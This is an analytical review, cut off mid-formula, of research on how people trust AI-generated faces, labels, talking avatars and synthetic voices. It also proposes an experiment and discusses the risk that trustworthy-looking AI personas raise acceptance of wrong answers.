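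The hiring experiment in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* tested generated faces in a setting closer to a real decision. In it, 570 US adults assessed applicants for a customer service job. They first rated the same four candidates, so the researchers could adjust for how strict each participant was. Then they saw eight more profiles with either ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs, or AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. The researchers mixed these eight with twelve candidates who had real photographs and were the same for everyone. Each profile's written qualifications stayed the same whichever face went with it.

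The table compares participants who saw generated faces with those who saw ordinary photographs. Ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Measure | The eight profiles with generated faces | The twelve real candidates among them |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Hireability | +0.16 | −0.15 |
| Advanced to an interview | 84.8% instead of 82.5%, not significant | 72.5% instead of 77.4% |

Candidates with generated faces benefited little. The 95 per cent interval for the trust advantage runs from 0.002 to 0.258, so it barely excludes zero. The interview rate had little room to rise, since participants already advanced more than four in five of these candidates when they had ordinary photographs. The two sets of eight faces also differed in ethnic make-up, which may have affected the comparison.

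The effect was larger on real people. Participants who had seen generated faces sent about five fewer of every hundred real candidates to an interview. Generated faces gained 0.13 points of trust and real ones lost 0.17, so someone comparing both kinds of candidate in one session would see a relative difference of 0.30 points.

Alvero and colleagues do not know what caused the lower ratings. Retouched photographs did not have this effect, but the retouching was much milder than the difference between the real and generated faces. The ratings did not fall further as participants saw more generated faces, and they were not reliably lower immediately after participants saw one. The experiment covered only one job and a simulated decision. It also used faces chosen for unusual attractiveness, so ordinary generated faces might do less harm to the real candidates beside them.

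### What a label does to a face

To isolate the effect of a label, Liefooghe, Oliveira and Leisten (2023), in *Are natural faces merely labelled as artificial trusted less?*, labelled some photographs of real faces as artificial. Across five experiments with 867 participants, people rated the faces labelled artificial as less trustworthy. Because every face was real, visual differences between real and artificial faces can't explain the lower ratings.

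The penalty was the same whether a face looked trustworthy or untrustworthy, attractive or unattractive. It also persisted when the researchers tried to change participants' attitudes to AI. In the fourth experiment, the faces indicated the time on a clock, sometimes wrongly. Prolific's *The psychology of human AI trust*, an interview with Manuel Oliveira, one of the researchers, reports that participants trusted the faces less when they gave the wrong time, but that the label penalty was the same whether the faces were right or wrong.

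The penalty disappeared in the fifth experiment, where each participant saw only faces labelled artificial or only faces labelled natural. Liefooghe and colleagues conclude that the penalty depends on contrast between the two categories. Mitrevska and colleagues describe a similar result for Airbnb hosts. People read the same human-written host profiles, which were attributed either to AI or to a person. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles.

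This helps to explain why Long and colleagues found almost no trust penalty in their study of profile pictures. Each participant saw only one kind of caption, either the photographer's credit or the AI disclosure. The AI caption lowered ratings of the picture's quality by 0.149 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered ratings of the person's trustworthiness by only 0.051 points on a nine-point scale (95 per cent interval about −0.27 to 0.17). The wording may also have reduced the effect, because the caption explained that the AI had worked from real photos of the person, which implied that the person was real.

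Their published model also gives an estimated trust score for each combination of picture and caption:

| | Photographer caption | AI caption |
|---|---|---|
| Professional photograph | 6.32 | 6.06 |
| AI portrait | 6.23 | 6.39 |

The AI caption seems to have lowered the scores of the real photographs and slightly raised those of the AI portraits. Under that caption, the AI portraits scored 0.33 points higher than the photographs, a barely significant difference. The team had not predicted this pattern, and the test for it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060), so it may be due to chance. If it is real, people may have trusted a portrait less when its caption did not match how it looked.

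The average may also hide opposite reactions. People who said they knew little about AI tended to give lower ratings to both the labelled pictures and the people in them, while people who said they knew a lot rated AI portraits with an AI caption higher. This analysis was exploratory and relied on a single question about AI knowledge, asked after the main task.

A label can also change how people read an expression. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real faces, each described beforehand as real or fake. Participants saw smiles as less positive when the faces were described as fake, and took longer to judge them. The brain's usual early response to a smile also largely disappeared, while its response to angry faces was the same under either description. If generated faces owe part of their advantage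 to a pleasant expression, a label might reduce that part. But the experiment did not measure how much people trusted the faces.

In an October 2026 study, Mitrevska and colleagues used EEG and eye tracking while 30 people looked at 240 faces, half of them generated, for four seconds each. Each face was labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or had no label, and some labels were wrong. Brain responses to generated and real faces did not differ clearly. Labels may have strengthened an early response linked to noticing a cue, and wrong labels may have strengthened a slightly later one linked to reassessing it. The estimated effects were 0.19 and 0.17 microvolts, and both intervals included zero.

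The eye-movement results were clearer. With a label, people fixated on generated faces about 4 per cent more often, and each fixation was about 5 per cent shorter. For real faces, the number of fixations hardly changed. Viewers may have looked back at the generated faces to check them against the label, since the team had set out to use generated faces that already looked artificial. Participants also had to judge after every picture whether AI had made it, so they were probably looking for signs of it. The researchers did not ask about trust, so their results can show only that people notice labels and that labels affect how they look at a face.

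### Suspicion without a label

Viewers can also suspect that an unlabelled face is artificial. About 7 per cent of Miller and colleagues' raters guessed that some of the faces were artificial, although nobody had mentioned AI. That figure is from 2023 and is for StyleGAN2 faces. It may well be higher now that many more people have seen AI-generated pictures.

Telling people that some faces are AI-generated can lead them to judge real faces as fake. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues had participants rate 109 photographs of real people with neutral expressions, each shown for half a second. The researchers then falsely told them that about half of the faces were AI-generated and showed them all again. On average, the 145 people in the final sample judged 44 per cent of the faces to be fake. Participants may have called so many faces fake because they expected to find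 that many. If they had been trying to reach a quota, however, their answers might have shifted as the session went on, and they did not.

People's choices of which faces to call fake were hard to predict. Consistent differences between faces explained about 10 per cent of the variation in the answers, and consistent differences between participants another 9 per cent.

Men were more likely to think a face was real the more attractive they found it, while women were more likely to think so when they found it either very attractive or very unattractive. Dolan's article describes these influences as strong, but the ratings explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. The link with trustworthiness was weaker still and appeared only among women. Its test statistic of 1.93 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The paper prints 0.0054,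 apparently by mistake.

Miller and colleagues found the opposite for attractiveness. According to PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023), participants were less likely to judge a face human if it was attractive, symmetrical or smooth-skinned. The pictures may explain the difference. Half of Miller and colleagues' faces were generated, so the most polished ones may have looked too perfect, while Makowski and colleagues used only plain photographs. Makowski's team also compared each participant's own ratings with that person's later guesses, and only for faces of the gender the participant was attracted to.

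If people suspect attractive faces more, they will suspect generated faces more often, and the trust-rating gap will narrow. If they suspect attractive faces less, generated faces may escape suspicion and keep their advantage.

In an earlier study cited by Makowski and colleagues, merely mentioning that some faces were AI-generated also lowered the average trust ratings of all of them. Royal Holloway's *People's trust of fake faces* reports that people are more likely to trust information from artificial faces when they take the faces to be real, but that their trust in any information they receive falls drastically once they realise AI images are in circulation. These findings are among the few that concern whether people rely on what they are told, not just how they rate generated faces.

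### How much of the gap depends on assuming a real person?

Viewers normally assume that both generated faces and photographs show real people. Because this assumption applies to both, it cannot by itself make generated faces look more trustworthy than photographs. It can, however, keep viewers from trusting generated faces less, as people do when they believe a face is artificial.

The effect of losing this protection depends on which faces people suspect. Let L be the number of points a face loses when viewers think it is artificial. Let g be the share of generated faces that they think are artificial, and r the share of real faces. Then

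new gap = old gap − L × (g − r)

If people suspect generated faces as often as real ones, the two rates of suspicion, g and r, are equal and the gap in trust ratings stays the same, although all the ratings may fall. When a set has equal numbers of real and generated faces, g − r equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it is zero at 50 per cent accuracy.

No published value of L covers all the relevant situations, so the table sets the penalty L at an assumed half a point and starts with Nightingale and Farid's gap of 0.34. Liefooghe and colleagues found the same penalty for faces of different trustworthiness and attractiveness, which gives some support for treating L as the same for every face.

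| What viewers know | g − r | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers, 48.2% accurate | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| Viewers taught to spot flaws, 59.0% accurate | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Faces as easy to spot as those in the hiring experiment | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Correct labels on every face | 1.00 | −0.16 |

Suspicion alone would therefore barely reduce the StyleGAN2 gap, because people cannot tell which faces to suspect. If the faces were easy to recognise as AI-generated, suspicion would remove most of the gap. Correct labels would reverse the gap at this penalty, but a penalty smaller than 0.34 points would not close it. With correct labels, Firefly faces would keep 0.17 points of their 0.67-point advantage.

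In the experiments Lancaster University describes, the Firefly faces received the highest trust ratings despite looking less realistic. This also suggests that the advantage comes from the pictures rather than from a belief that they are real. But the raters might have trusted the faces less if asked to consider whether they were real, so the result does not show that the advantage survives disclosure.

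The penalty also depends on what else viewers see. When labelled generated faces appear beside faces marked as real, viewers have the contrast that produced the penalty in Liefooghe and colleagues' experiments, and the StyleGAN2 gap could well disappear. When every face carries the same AI label, the penalty seems to be small. The upper end of Long and colleagues' estimate is 0.27 points on their nine-point scale, or about 0.2 on a seven-point scale, which is less than either Lancaster gap. But their participants knew that each portrait represented a real person, and a label stating that the person does not exist could produce a larger penalty.

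## Does the effect carry over to avatars that move and talk?

Developers are starting to give talking AI systems faces. In July 2025, xAI added animated characters that paying users of its Grok app can talk to. In January 2026, the hardware company Razer announced a companion that appears as a 5.5-inch hologram on the user's desk. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, describe both products and note that the effect of adding a visible avatar to a voice still needs testing.

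No published experiment appears to have measured the trust-rating gap in faces that move and talk. The closest experiments compare avatars with the filmed people they copy, realistic avatars with cartoons, or voices with and without a face.

### What changes when a face becomes an agent

Avatar software usually takes a picture or recording of a face and a speech track, then generates video in which the mouth, eyes and head move. Someone posting a portrait picks one image, but a minute of video at 25 frames a second contains 1,500, and viewers' impressions also depend on how the face moves from one to the next.

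*Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* compared filmed expressions with two artificial versions of each, a deepfake and a morph that changes smoothly from the film's first frame to its last. Viewers found the deepfakes about as genuine as the films but the happy and sad morphs less genuine, which suggests that the movement between those two frames matters. A generated face could therefore have a trustworthy smile in a photograph but lose that benefit in a video if the smile forms unnaturally. Angry faces looked about equally genuine in every version, so unnatural movement may harm friendly expressions more than angry ones.

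An avatar's expression also has to suit what it says. A slight smile makes a portrait look more trustworthy, but an avatar that keeps smiling while delivering bad news may seem callous.

Most people in portraits look straight at the camera, and research on human faces generally finds that a direct gaze makes a face look more trustworthy. An agent that never looks away may not have the same effect. *Trust in AI Agent* cites an experiment in which a robot's constant gaze seemed to signal dominance rather than trustworthiness, especially to women. The experiment had only 52 participants, 14 of them men, so it needs repeating.

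Lips have to close for a "p", "b" or "m" and round for an "oo". When an avatar's lips miss these shapes or make them late, viewers get a sign that the face is artificial, which a good still picture would not give them. Simple avatars do not match mouth shapes to speech sounds. The one that Hamada and Gu built moves its mouth according to features of the audio, such as loudness, without identifying the speech sounds.

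The voice creates an impression of its own, which may strengthen the face's or contradict it. The replies matter too, because users can judge the system's reliability only by whether its replies are right or wrong. The tone of the replies can also affect trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with more than 200 people, users felt more social presence, the sense of being with someone, with a complimentary language-model agent than with a neutral one (4.10 against 3.56). Users who felt more presence also trusted the agent more. An avatar's face could easily matter less than what the avatar says and how it says it.

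### Does a trustworthy face stay trustworthy when it moves?

Faces that differ in how trustworthy they look still differ when they move and talk. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025) started with 120 computer-generated faces from Oosterhof and Todorov's database, a third of which looked trustworthy, a third neutral and a third untrustworthy. Forty men recorded short videos introducing themselves by name, and deepfake software transferred their movements to the faces. The researchers added the men's voices, using each voice for all three kinds of face so that differences between voices would not favor any one kind.

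One hundred people watched these clips, each one to three seconds long, and rated the characters' trustworthiness from 1 to 9. The trustworthy-looking faces still scored highest and the untrustworthy-looking ones lowest, but the difference between them was only about 0.36 standard deviations of the ratings. In the face model, these two sets of faces were six standard deviations apart, much further than most real faces are. Nobody in this experiment rated the still versions, so we can't tell how much of the original difference the movement and voices removed.

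All of these faces were computer-made. When viewers compare generated faces with real ones, movement can also give the generated ones away. In *SynthForensics* (2026), participants compared synthetic videos of people with real footage and could rate the two as equal. They found the synthetic video more realistic in only 23.8 per cent of pairs, and they flagged 40.2 per cent of the synthetic videos as possible fakes. The same videos easily beat older deepfakes, so the gap with real footage is narrowing.

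*Synthetic Realities* (2026) suggests that how an AI clip is made strongly affects whether people recognise it as AI. Its 87 participants judged 36 clips, half of them real, and were right 60 per cent of the time. They recognised 79 per cent of the AI clips made by animating a still image, but only 43 per cent of those made from a written description. They also mistook 36 per cent of the real clips for AI.

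The earlier formula for suspicion shows roughly what this could do to the trust-rating gap. With the same assumed half-point penalty for seeming artificial and a starting gap of 0.34 points, it gives:

- animated stills: 0.34 − 0.5 × (0.79 − 0.36) ≈ 0.13 points
- video from a written description: 0.34 − 0.5 × (0.43 − 0.36) ≈ 0.31 points

A talking portrait is usually an animated still, so the first figure is more relevant. It probably overstates the loss for a casual viewer, since the participants were looking for fakes. But the clips showed historical scenes, films and nature rather than talking heads, and people may notice flaws in a face more quickly.

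### Talking avatars against filmed people

The closest thing to a direct test is *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* (Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz, 2026). The researchers asked 650 US adults to imagine having a dental implant, then showed each of them a video of a woman explaining how to look after the wound. The woman was real, a nearly photorealistic avatar or a cartoonish avatar, and the script was always the same. Two more groups saw one of the avatars after learning that the video was AI-generated.

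Participants said how likely they were to follow the instructions and to return to the same dentist, from 1 to 7.

| Speaker | Follow the instructions | Return to the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Real woman | 6.52 | 6.48 |
| Realistic avatar | 6.53 | 6.32 |
| Realistic avatar, labelled | 6.36 | 6.17 |
| Cartoonish avatar | 6.27 | 5.97 |
| Cartoonish avatar, labelled | 6.42 | 6.16 |

Without a label, the realistic avatar did as well as the real woman. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in intention to follow the instructions runs from −0.19 to 0.21, so a difference as large as the still-photo gap is unlikely in either direction. But an advantage for the avatar would have been hard to detect, because most people intend to follow a dentist's instructions whoever reads them out, and people who watched the real woman already averaged 6.5 out of 7.

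The two measures also cover intentions rather than how trustworthy the speaker looked. Viewers rated the realistic avatar's appearance lower than the real woman's, whereas generated still faces tend to look more attractive than photographed ones. Each condition had only one speaker, so the difference may come from the particular woman or avatar used. The researchers made the videos in December 2023, and avatar software has improved since.

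They compared each avatar with the real woman and concluded that disclosure made people less likely to return to the dentist. Comparing the same avatar with and without the label isolates the label's effect better. The label lowered the realistic avatar's score for returning by 0.16 points, with a standard error of about 0.13 by my calculation from the published figures, so the drop could easily be chance. It raised the cartoonish avatar's score by 0.19 points, which could also be chance. If the pattern is real, a label may make a realistic avatar slightly less appealing but help people make sense of a cartoonish one.

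A second experiment, with 256 people, compared realistic male and female avatars. Women were more willing to follow the male avatar's instructions (6.69 against 6.37), while men showed no reliable preference. In Nightingale and Farid's still-face ratings, women's faces had scored 0.58 points higher than men's. Apparently, people can rate one face higher but be more willing to follow instructions from another. Clothing could also explain the result, since the man wore a jacket and the woman a blouse.

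### When the avatar copies a real therapist

A more emotional setting gave a less favourable result. Bauermann and Rief (2026), in *Photorealistic avatars can help to improve treatment outcome expectations*, filmed a therapist and made a photorealistic copy of her with the avatar software HeyGen. The 484 participants imagined that they felt depressed and had little hope that therapy would help. They watched one video of the therapist expressing sympathy and another of her explaining that treatment works for most people. Each video showed either the therapist herself or her avatar, and participants read beforehand which one they would see.

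After the first video, people who saw the real therapist rated her empathy at about 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for the avatar. They also felt a stronger alliance with her, meaning a sense of working together towards shared goals. Their alliance scores averaged 45.1 on a scale from 12 to 60, compared with 40.6 for the avatar.

Bauermann and Rief report that the avatar seemed just as warm as the therapist after the first video, but their own table makes this doubtful. Two groups had seen the same human video by that point, yet their warmth scores differ by 0.69 on a five-point scale. That is almost six standard errors, a difference random assignment should not produce. The scores make much more sense if people gave them after the second video. In that case, the avatar averaged about 3.4 for warmth and the therapist about 3.9, so the avatar scored lower on warmth as well as empathy.

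People who saw the therapist first and the avatar second reported less alliance after the switch, with scores falling from 45.5 to 41.5. People who saw the avatar both times also finished at 41.5, so the switch simply brought the first group down to the avatar's usual score. Bauermann and Rief attribute the fall partly to the avatar looking worse after a real person, but that contrast isn't needed to explain it.

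Participants were told whether they were watching an avatar, and the avatar also moved badly, repeating the same gestures and making random facial expressions that did not match its speech. Bauermann and Rief acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the movement. The label was not always convincing either. Sixteen people commented on the therapists, and several of them said they could not tell whether they had seen an avatar or a human.

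Both experiments involved copies or close equivalents of one real person, and neither found an advantage for the avatar. *Avatars versus the people* (Nasser Oesterreich, Fysh and Bindemann, 2026) also used copies, made from high-resolution 3D scans of real people's faces. According to Benadof and colleagues, the photorealistic avatars matched the photographs for trustworthiness. Long and colleagues likewise found no reliable difference between AI portraits and photographs of the same people.

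Avatars that copy real people may not show the effect. A copy keeps the looks of the person it is based on, whereas StyleGAN2 and Firefly invent people and can make them more typical or attractive than the average photographed person. If the trust-rating gap comes mainly from those qualities, it should appear with invented speakers and largely disappear with copies.

### The uncanny valley

In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like artificial figures more as the figures become more humanlike, until they look almost but not quite human. At that point liking drops sharply, and it recovers only when the figures become fully convincing. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley and expected movement to deepen it. A generated face might therefore be convincing in a photograph but unsettling in a video, which would reverse the trust advantage seen in still photos.

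Benadof and colleagues' results don't show this dip. Their cartoonish avatar did worst, while the realistic one, which the valley theory puts at greater risk, did as well as the real woman. They cite a science-communication experiment in which realistic avatars also scored higher than stylised ones for expertise, integrity and benevolence. But comparing two levels of realism can't reveal a valley, because detecting a dip in the middle takes at least three. Benadof and colleagues had three levels, though with only one avatar at each of the two artificial ones.

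Patients also seem to tolerate realistic avatars of doctors they know. In *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, a pilot study, surgical patients watched an avatar of their own surgeon. They all found it trustworthy and rated its eeriness at 1.57 out of 5, although it was generally easy to recognise as artificial. Their trust may have come from knowing the surgeon, so we can't infer from this result how they would react to an invented doctor.

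Eeriness and trust are also separate measurements, since someone can find a character slightly eerie and still accept its advice about wound care. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, includes a three-part study of film characters and computer-generated people, with 22, 21 and 65 participants. The study measured the uncanny valley by how human, eerie and familiar the characters seemed.

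Poor synchronisation seems a more practical problem than the uncanny valley as Mori described it. *Psychological mechanisms linking AI hallucinations to user trust and behavioral intentions* cites research in which viewers lost trust in AI-made teaching videos because the facial expressions, movements or speech were not natural enough. This agrees with the low empathy scores of the badly synchronised therapist. To measure the effect of poor synchronisation properly, researchers would have to show the same face and voice with the lips on time, slightly late and very late. Bauermann and Rief recommend varying synchrony separately from whether the speaker is human.

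### Synthetic voices

The best parallel to the still-photo effect is in voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared recordings of 40 people with artificial voices from ElevenLabs, a speech-generation company. Some were generic voices that belonged to no real person, and others were clones that each imitated one of the 40 people. Two panels of 50 British listeners heard single sentences and rated them from 0 to 100, giving the trust ratings before they learned that some of the voices were artificial.

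| | Human recordings | AI voices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic voices: trustworthiness | 53.8 | 57.9 | +4.1 |
| Generic voices: sounded real | 64.0 | 44.7 | −19.3 |
| Clones: trustworthiness | 57.1 | 58.9 | +1.8, not significant |
| Clones: sounded real | 57.6 | 56.6 | −1.0, not significant |

Generic voices sounded much less real than human voices but slightly more trustworthy, the same pattern found for Firefly faces in the Lancaster experiments. Their trustworthiness advantage was about 4 per cent of the scale, compared with 5.7 per cent for StyleGAN2 faces in 2022. Voice clones, like portraits that copy a real person, had no reliable advantage. This fits the idea that invented faces and voices score higher because they don't have to resemble a particular person.

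The human recordings might partly explain the difference, as the Flickr snapshots might for faces. The recordings were of volunteers reading sentences aloud for a speech database, while developers design generic voices for advertisements and audiobooks. A comparison with trained voice actors would be stricter. The generic voices also sounded far more dominant than the human ones (58.1 against 40.4), which could suit a newsreader but put people off in a companion.

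Averageness does not seem to make people trust a voice more. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025) found in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* that people trusted voices more when these resembled their own, but not when the voices were close to average. A voice that resembles the user's might therefore win more trust than a typical one, and software can now imitate a voice from a short sample.

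An avatar combines a face with a voice, and either can reveal that it is artificial. Ivory and colleagues found no sign that people who were good at spotting generated faces were also good at spotting generated voices. If a viewer had a 40 per cent chance of spotting each, and the two chances were independent, the chance of spotting at least one would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). An unconvincing voice could therefore reduce the benefit of a convincing face.

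### Conversations with and without a face

Older research suggested that a face would help. *Wait for It* (2026) summarises a 2003 study by Nowak and Biocca, who found that people felt more social presence when they could see an image of the other party than when they could not. Particular facial features also matter on robots. *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025) describes an experiment at the University of Sheffield with Furhat, a robot with a projected face. Participants sat opposite it and rated eight faces that differed in eye size, eye shape and eyebrow width. They found round eyes more trustworthy than narrow ones, but eye size made no reliable difference.

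Neither result shows that people trust a talking agent more when it has a face. One of the few direct comparisons with a language-model agent points slightly the other way. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), participants rated an agent for peer support, the kind of help that people with similar problems give one another, on a scale from 0 to 10. The agent ran on either a generic model or one designed for the task, and spoke either as a voice alone or through a virtual human.

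| | Voice only | Virtual human |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7.50 | 7.05 |
| Quality | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| Effectiveness | 8.15 | 7.20 |

The 0.45-point loss of trust is larger than the 0.35 points that the specialised model gained over the generic one. But trust ratings varied by 1.5 to 1.8 points from one rating to the next. If different people had rated each version, reliably detecting a 0.45-point difference would have taken around 200 people per version. The loss could well be due to chance, or to a flaw in one virtual human. Still, the results suggest that a face does not automatically help, even in a conversation about feelings.

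Other studies have linked an agent's appearance to trust without removing the face. In *Medical students' perceptions of AI-based feedback and feedforward on communication skills*, students who found an avatar more human-like also tended to trust its feedback more. The correlation was 0.345, so perceived human-likeness and trust share about 12 per cent of their variation. The avatar's human-likeness may have increased trust, or students who liked the feedback may have rated everything about the avatar more favourably.

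*A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025) tested a medical avatar by showing people a video of it. The avatar used a language model and looked up information before answering. The written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most to viewers' trust, perhaps because the sound was not always clear. The hospital uniform contributed least, although its effect was still positive. Viewers trusted the avatar less when they imagined being the patient than when they imagined being the patient's relative.

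### Separating the face from the conversation

In a live conversation, a face can also change what people say. Someone who feels more at ease might ask better questions, get better answers, and trust the agent more because of them. Hamada and Gu call the overall result the total effect of the avatar. The direct effect is what the face contributes when the conversation stays the same.

Hamada and Gu warn against measuring the direct effect by asking users how interesting the conversation was and then comparing only those who gave similar scores. The face may have made the conversation interesting, so users with similar scores are no longer a random selection from the two groups. For example, if shy people find a conversation interesting only when they can see a face, then among the users who found it interesting, the group with a face would contain more shy people, and any difference in trust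 could come from shyness. Researchers instead have to fix the content in advance, for instance by playing everyone the same recorded answers.

Hamada and Gu's tool, Deskmate, can measure the total effect. It shows an avatar beside an ordinary commercial voice service, such as ChatGPT's, and moves the avatar's mouth along with the sound. An experimenter can randomly assign participants to see no avatar, a motionless one or a moving one, without changing the service. Comparing the motionless and moving avatars would show how much movement adds. As of November 2026, Hamada and Gu had built and described the tool but had not tested whether the avatar changes anything.

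Making technology more human-like does not always change what people do. Hamada and Gu cite a four-week randomised trial in which people used a chatbot through text or one of two kinds of voice. The researchers found no significant effect of the format on loneliness or on how much people socialised with others. Similarly, a face could change how an agent seems without changing how people use it.

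### Does the first impression last?

People can learn from experience whether an agent is reliable, and a simple model shows how quickly this could outweigh its face. Suppose a user treats the first impression as though it were k earlier answers, of which a share p₀ were right. After n real answers, of which a share a were right, the user's estimate of the agent's reliability is

(k × p₀ + n × a) / (k + n)

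If one face raises p₀ by d more than another, the two estimates differ by d × k / (k + n) after n answers. With k = 10, half of the initial difference is left after 10 answers and a tenth after 90. So a trustworthy-looking face would matter most for agents that people use once or twice, such as a caller from an unknown company.

In a second experiment, with 199 people, Van der Biest and colleagues tested how advisers' faces affect people's response to advice. In each of 96 rounds, participants had three seconds to decide whether more dots in a cloud were drifting left or right. A talking face above the dots said "left" or "right". Four of the faces looked trustworthy and four looked untrustworthy. Their advice was always correct on easy rounds and correct 78 per cent of the time on hard ones.

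On hard rounds with correct advice, participants agreed with trustworthy-looking advisers 78.3 per cent of the time and with untrustworthy-looking ones 79.2 per cent of the time. They also took almost exactly as long to decide with both and were equally confident. The researchers found no significant difference, and the results also passed a statistical test designed to show that two results are practically the same.

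The advice influenced participants' choices. On hard rounds, they chose the right direction 78.8 per cent of the time after good advice and 61.2 per cent after bad advice. The advisers' appearance apparently did not influence them.

Faces may still influence whether people follow advice. Participants could check the advice against the dots, and both kinds of adviser were equally reliable, so any first impression may have faded early in the experiment. The researchers also hadn't asked anyone to rate these eight faces after animating them. They cite an earlier study in which people followed trustworthy-looking advisers more, and more quickly, when the decision was a matter of personal preference. Such decisions have no plainly right answer, so users have little besides the adviser to go on.

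The model also assumes that users can tell when an answer is wrong. Someone asking an avatar about a rare illness usually can't, and may take a fluent, friendly wrong answer as further evidence of competence. Then k + n grows but the face's advantage does not shrink, because the face is part of why each new answer looks right. People put off by the first impression may also leave before they have seen enough good answers to change their minds.

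Most evidence about longer use concerns companion apps. Hamada and Gu cite interviews with 18 people who had become friends with one called Replika. They said they started out of curiosity and grew closer to it as they trusted it more and told it more about themselves. Since the interviews included only people who had become friends with the app, we can't tell from them what share of users never do. We also can't tell what the avatar's face contributed.

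Hamada and Gu also cite research on companies changing systems that people were attached to. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature and OpenAI introduced GPT-5, negative reactions rose and more users demanded the old version back, so a relationship can suffer even if the face stays the same. Impressions of the agent may matter most near the beginning. Bauermann and Rief describe counselling through live avatars in which the link between the therapist's presence and the therapeutic alliance was strongest in the earliest sessions and had faded by the last one.

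### Does it help to know that the agent is an AI?

A label adds little for people who open a voice assistant, because they already know it is an AI. But people who see a spokesperson in an advertisement may assume the speaker is a real person, and a label could correct that assumption. *From AI labels to trust* reports that viewers who found AI-generated videos more authentic saw less risk in them and trusted them more. These are associations, so people who already trusted a video may have been more willing to call it authentic.

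The trust-rating gap in the still-photo studies comes from people who had no reason to think that any face was artificial, much like people who see an unlabelled advertisement or get a scam call. For an assistant, the question is whether people prefer a generated face to other faces when they know that no person is behind any of them. Van der Biest and colleagues' first experiment suggests that people still rank obviously artificial faces by how trustworthy they look, but it does not show whether a photorealistic face would do better than a cartoon or no face.

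### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test of the trust-rating gap in talking faces would need invented people, many of them, and a way of separating the face from the quality of the animation. Researchers could film 100 people reading the same short script, each looking into the camera in similar light. They would then make three versions of each clip:

| Version | Face | Voice and movement |
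|---|---|---|
| Original film | The person | The person's own |
| Animated photograph | A still picture of the same person | Copied from the film |
| Animated generated face | An invented person of the same age, gender and race, in the same light | Copied from the film |

All three versions of a clip would have the same script, the same voice and very nearly the same gestures. The difference between the film and the animated photograph is the cost of animation, since the person is the same. The difference between the two animated versions is the effect of the generated face. Adding them gives the difference between a generated speaker and a filmed one:

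generated − film = (generated − photograph) + (photograph − film)

If the generated face added 0.34 points and the animation subtracted 0.40, researchers who compared only generated speakers with filmed ones would find a difference of −0.06. They would probably report no effect, although both effects were substantial. Better animation software would then restore the generated face's advantage.

Half of the viewers should see no label and half a correct one. Each person should see only one version, because mixed sets create contrasts between real and artificial faces. A more ambitious study could separate what viewers know from what they guess by copying the design of *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults*, in which some viewers are told that the speaker is AI-generated, some that the speaker is human, some that the origin is unknown, and some nothing.

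The number of speakers matters as much as the number of viewers. If the average scores of single faces have a standard deviation of 0.6, and viewers' ratings of the same speaker vary by about 1.3 points, the standard error of the difference between two versions is roughly

√(2 × (0.6² / speakers + 1.3² / viewers))

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.34 points, researchers need a standard error of about 0.12. With 100 speakers, they would need about 450 viewers for each combination of version and label, or 2,700 in all. With fewer than about 50 speakers, no number of viewers would be enough.

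The first stage would use the same seven-point trust question as the still-photo studies, so that the results could be compared with the gaps those studies found. In the second stage, participants would all ask questions of the same language model, through a realistic generated face, a stylised face or a voice alone, and the researchers would make its answers right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. One group would hear recorded answers, to isolate the direct effect of the face, and another would converse freely, to show the total effect.

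The most useful measurement would be how often people accept wrong answers, because a face that raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally makes people more trusting without helping them judge the agent. The researchers could also compare what people reveal about themselves, as *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) does by analysing the themes people raise with a human, a robot and a disembodied agent. Repeating the sessions over several weeks would show whether the 60 per cent agent keeps any advantage from its face once users have had time to notice its mistakes.

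## How trustworthy should an AI persona look?

Companies are already choosing faces for their AI systems without results from an experiment like that one. A more trustworthy-looking face may lead people to rely on a system more, but it doesn't improve the system's answers. The extra trust helps people who were too wary of a good system and harms people who were already accepting too many of its mistakes.

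The effect on any one decision is probably small. The 0.34-point StyleGAN2 gap was worth 2 or 3 pounds in every 100, by the rough conversion from trust games. But a company can show one face to millions of people. Suppose an assistant gives ten million answers a day, one million of them wrong, and a new face raises the share of wrong answers that users accept by one percentage point. Users would then accept 10,000 more wrong answers every day.

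### How designers control the impression

Designers can now easily adjust how trustworthy a face looks. Chicago Booth Review's *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?* (2022) describes how Joshua Peterson, Stefan Uddenberg and colleagues combined an image generator with more than a million judgments of over 1,000 face images. Their models can edit a photograph or generate a new face to look older, heavier, more intelligent or more trustworthy, and the result still looks like a photograph.

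The researchers tested the models on about 1,000 people, each of whom judged 150 faces on one of ten attributes. Fifty of the faces were invented, 50 were altered photographs, and some were repeated to check that people answered consistently. Participants' impressions shifted as the models had predicted.

The usual way to build such a tool is to fit a straight-line model to the ratings. If the generator represents a face as a list of numbers w, the model is

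rating ≈ a + b·w

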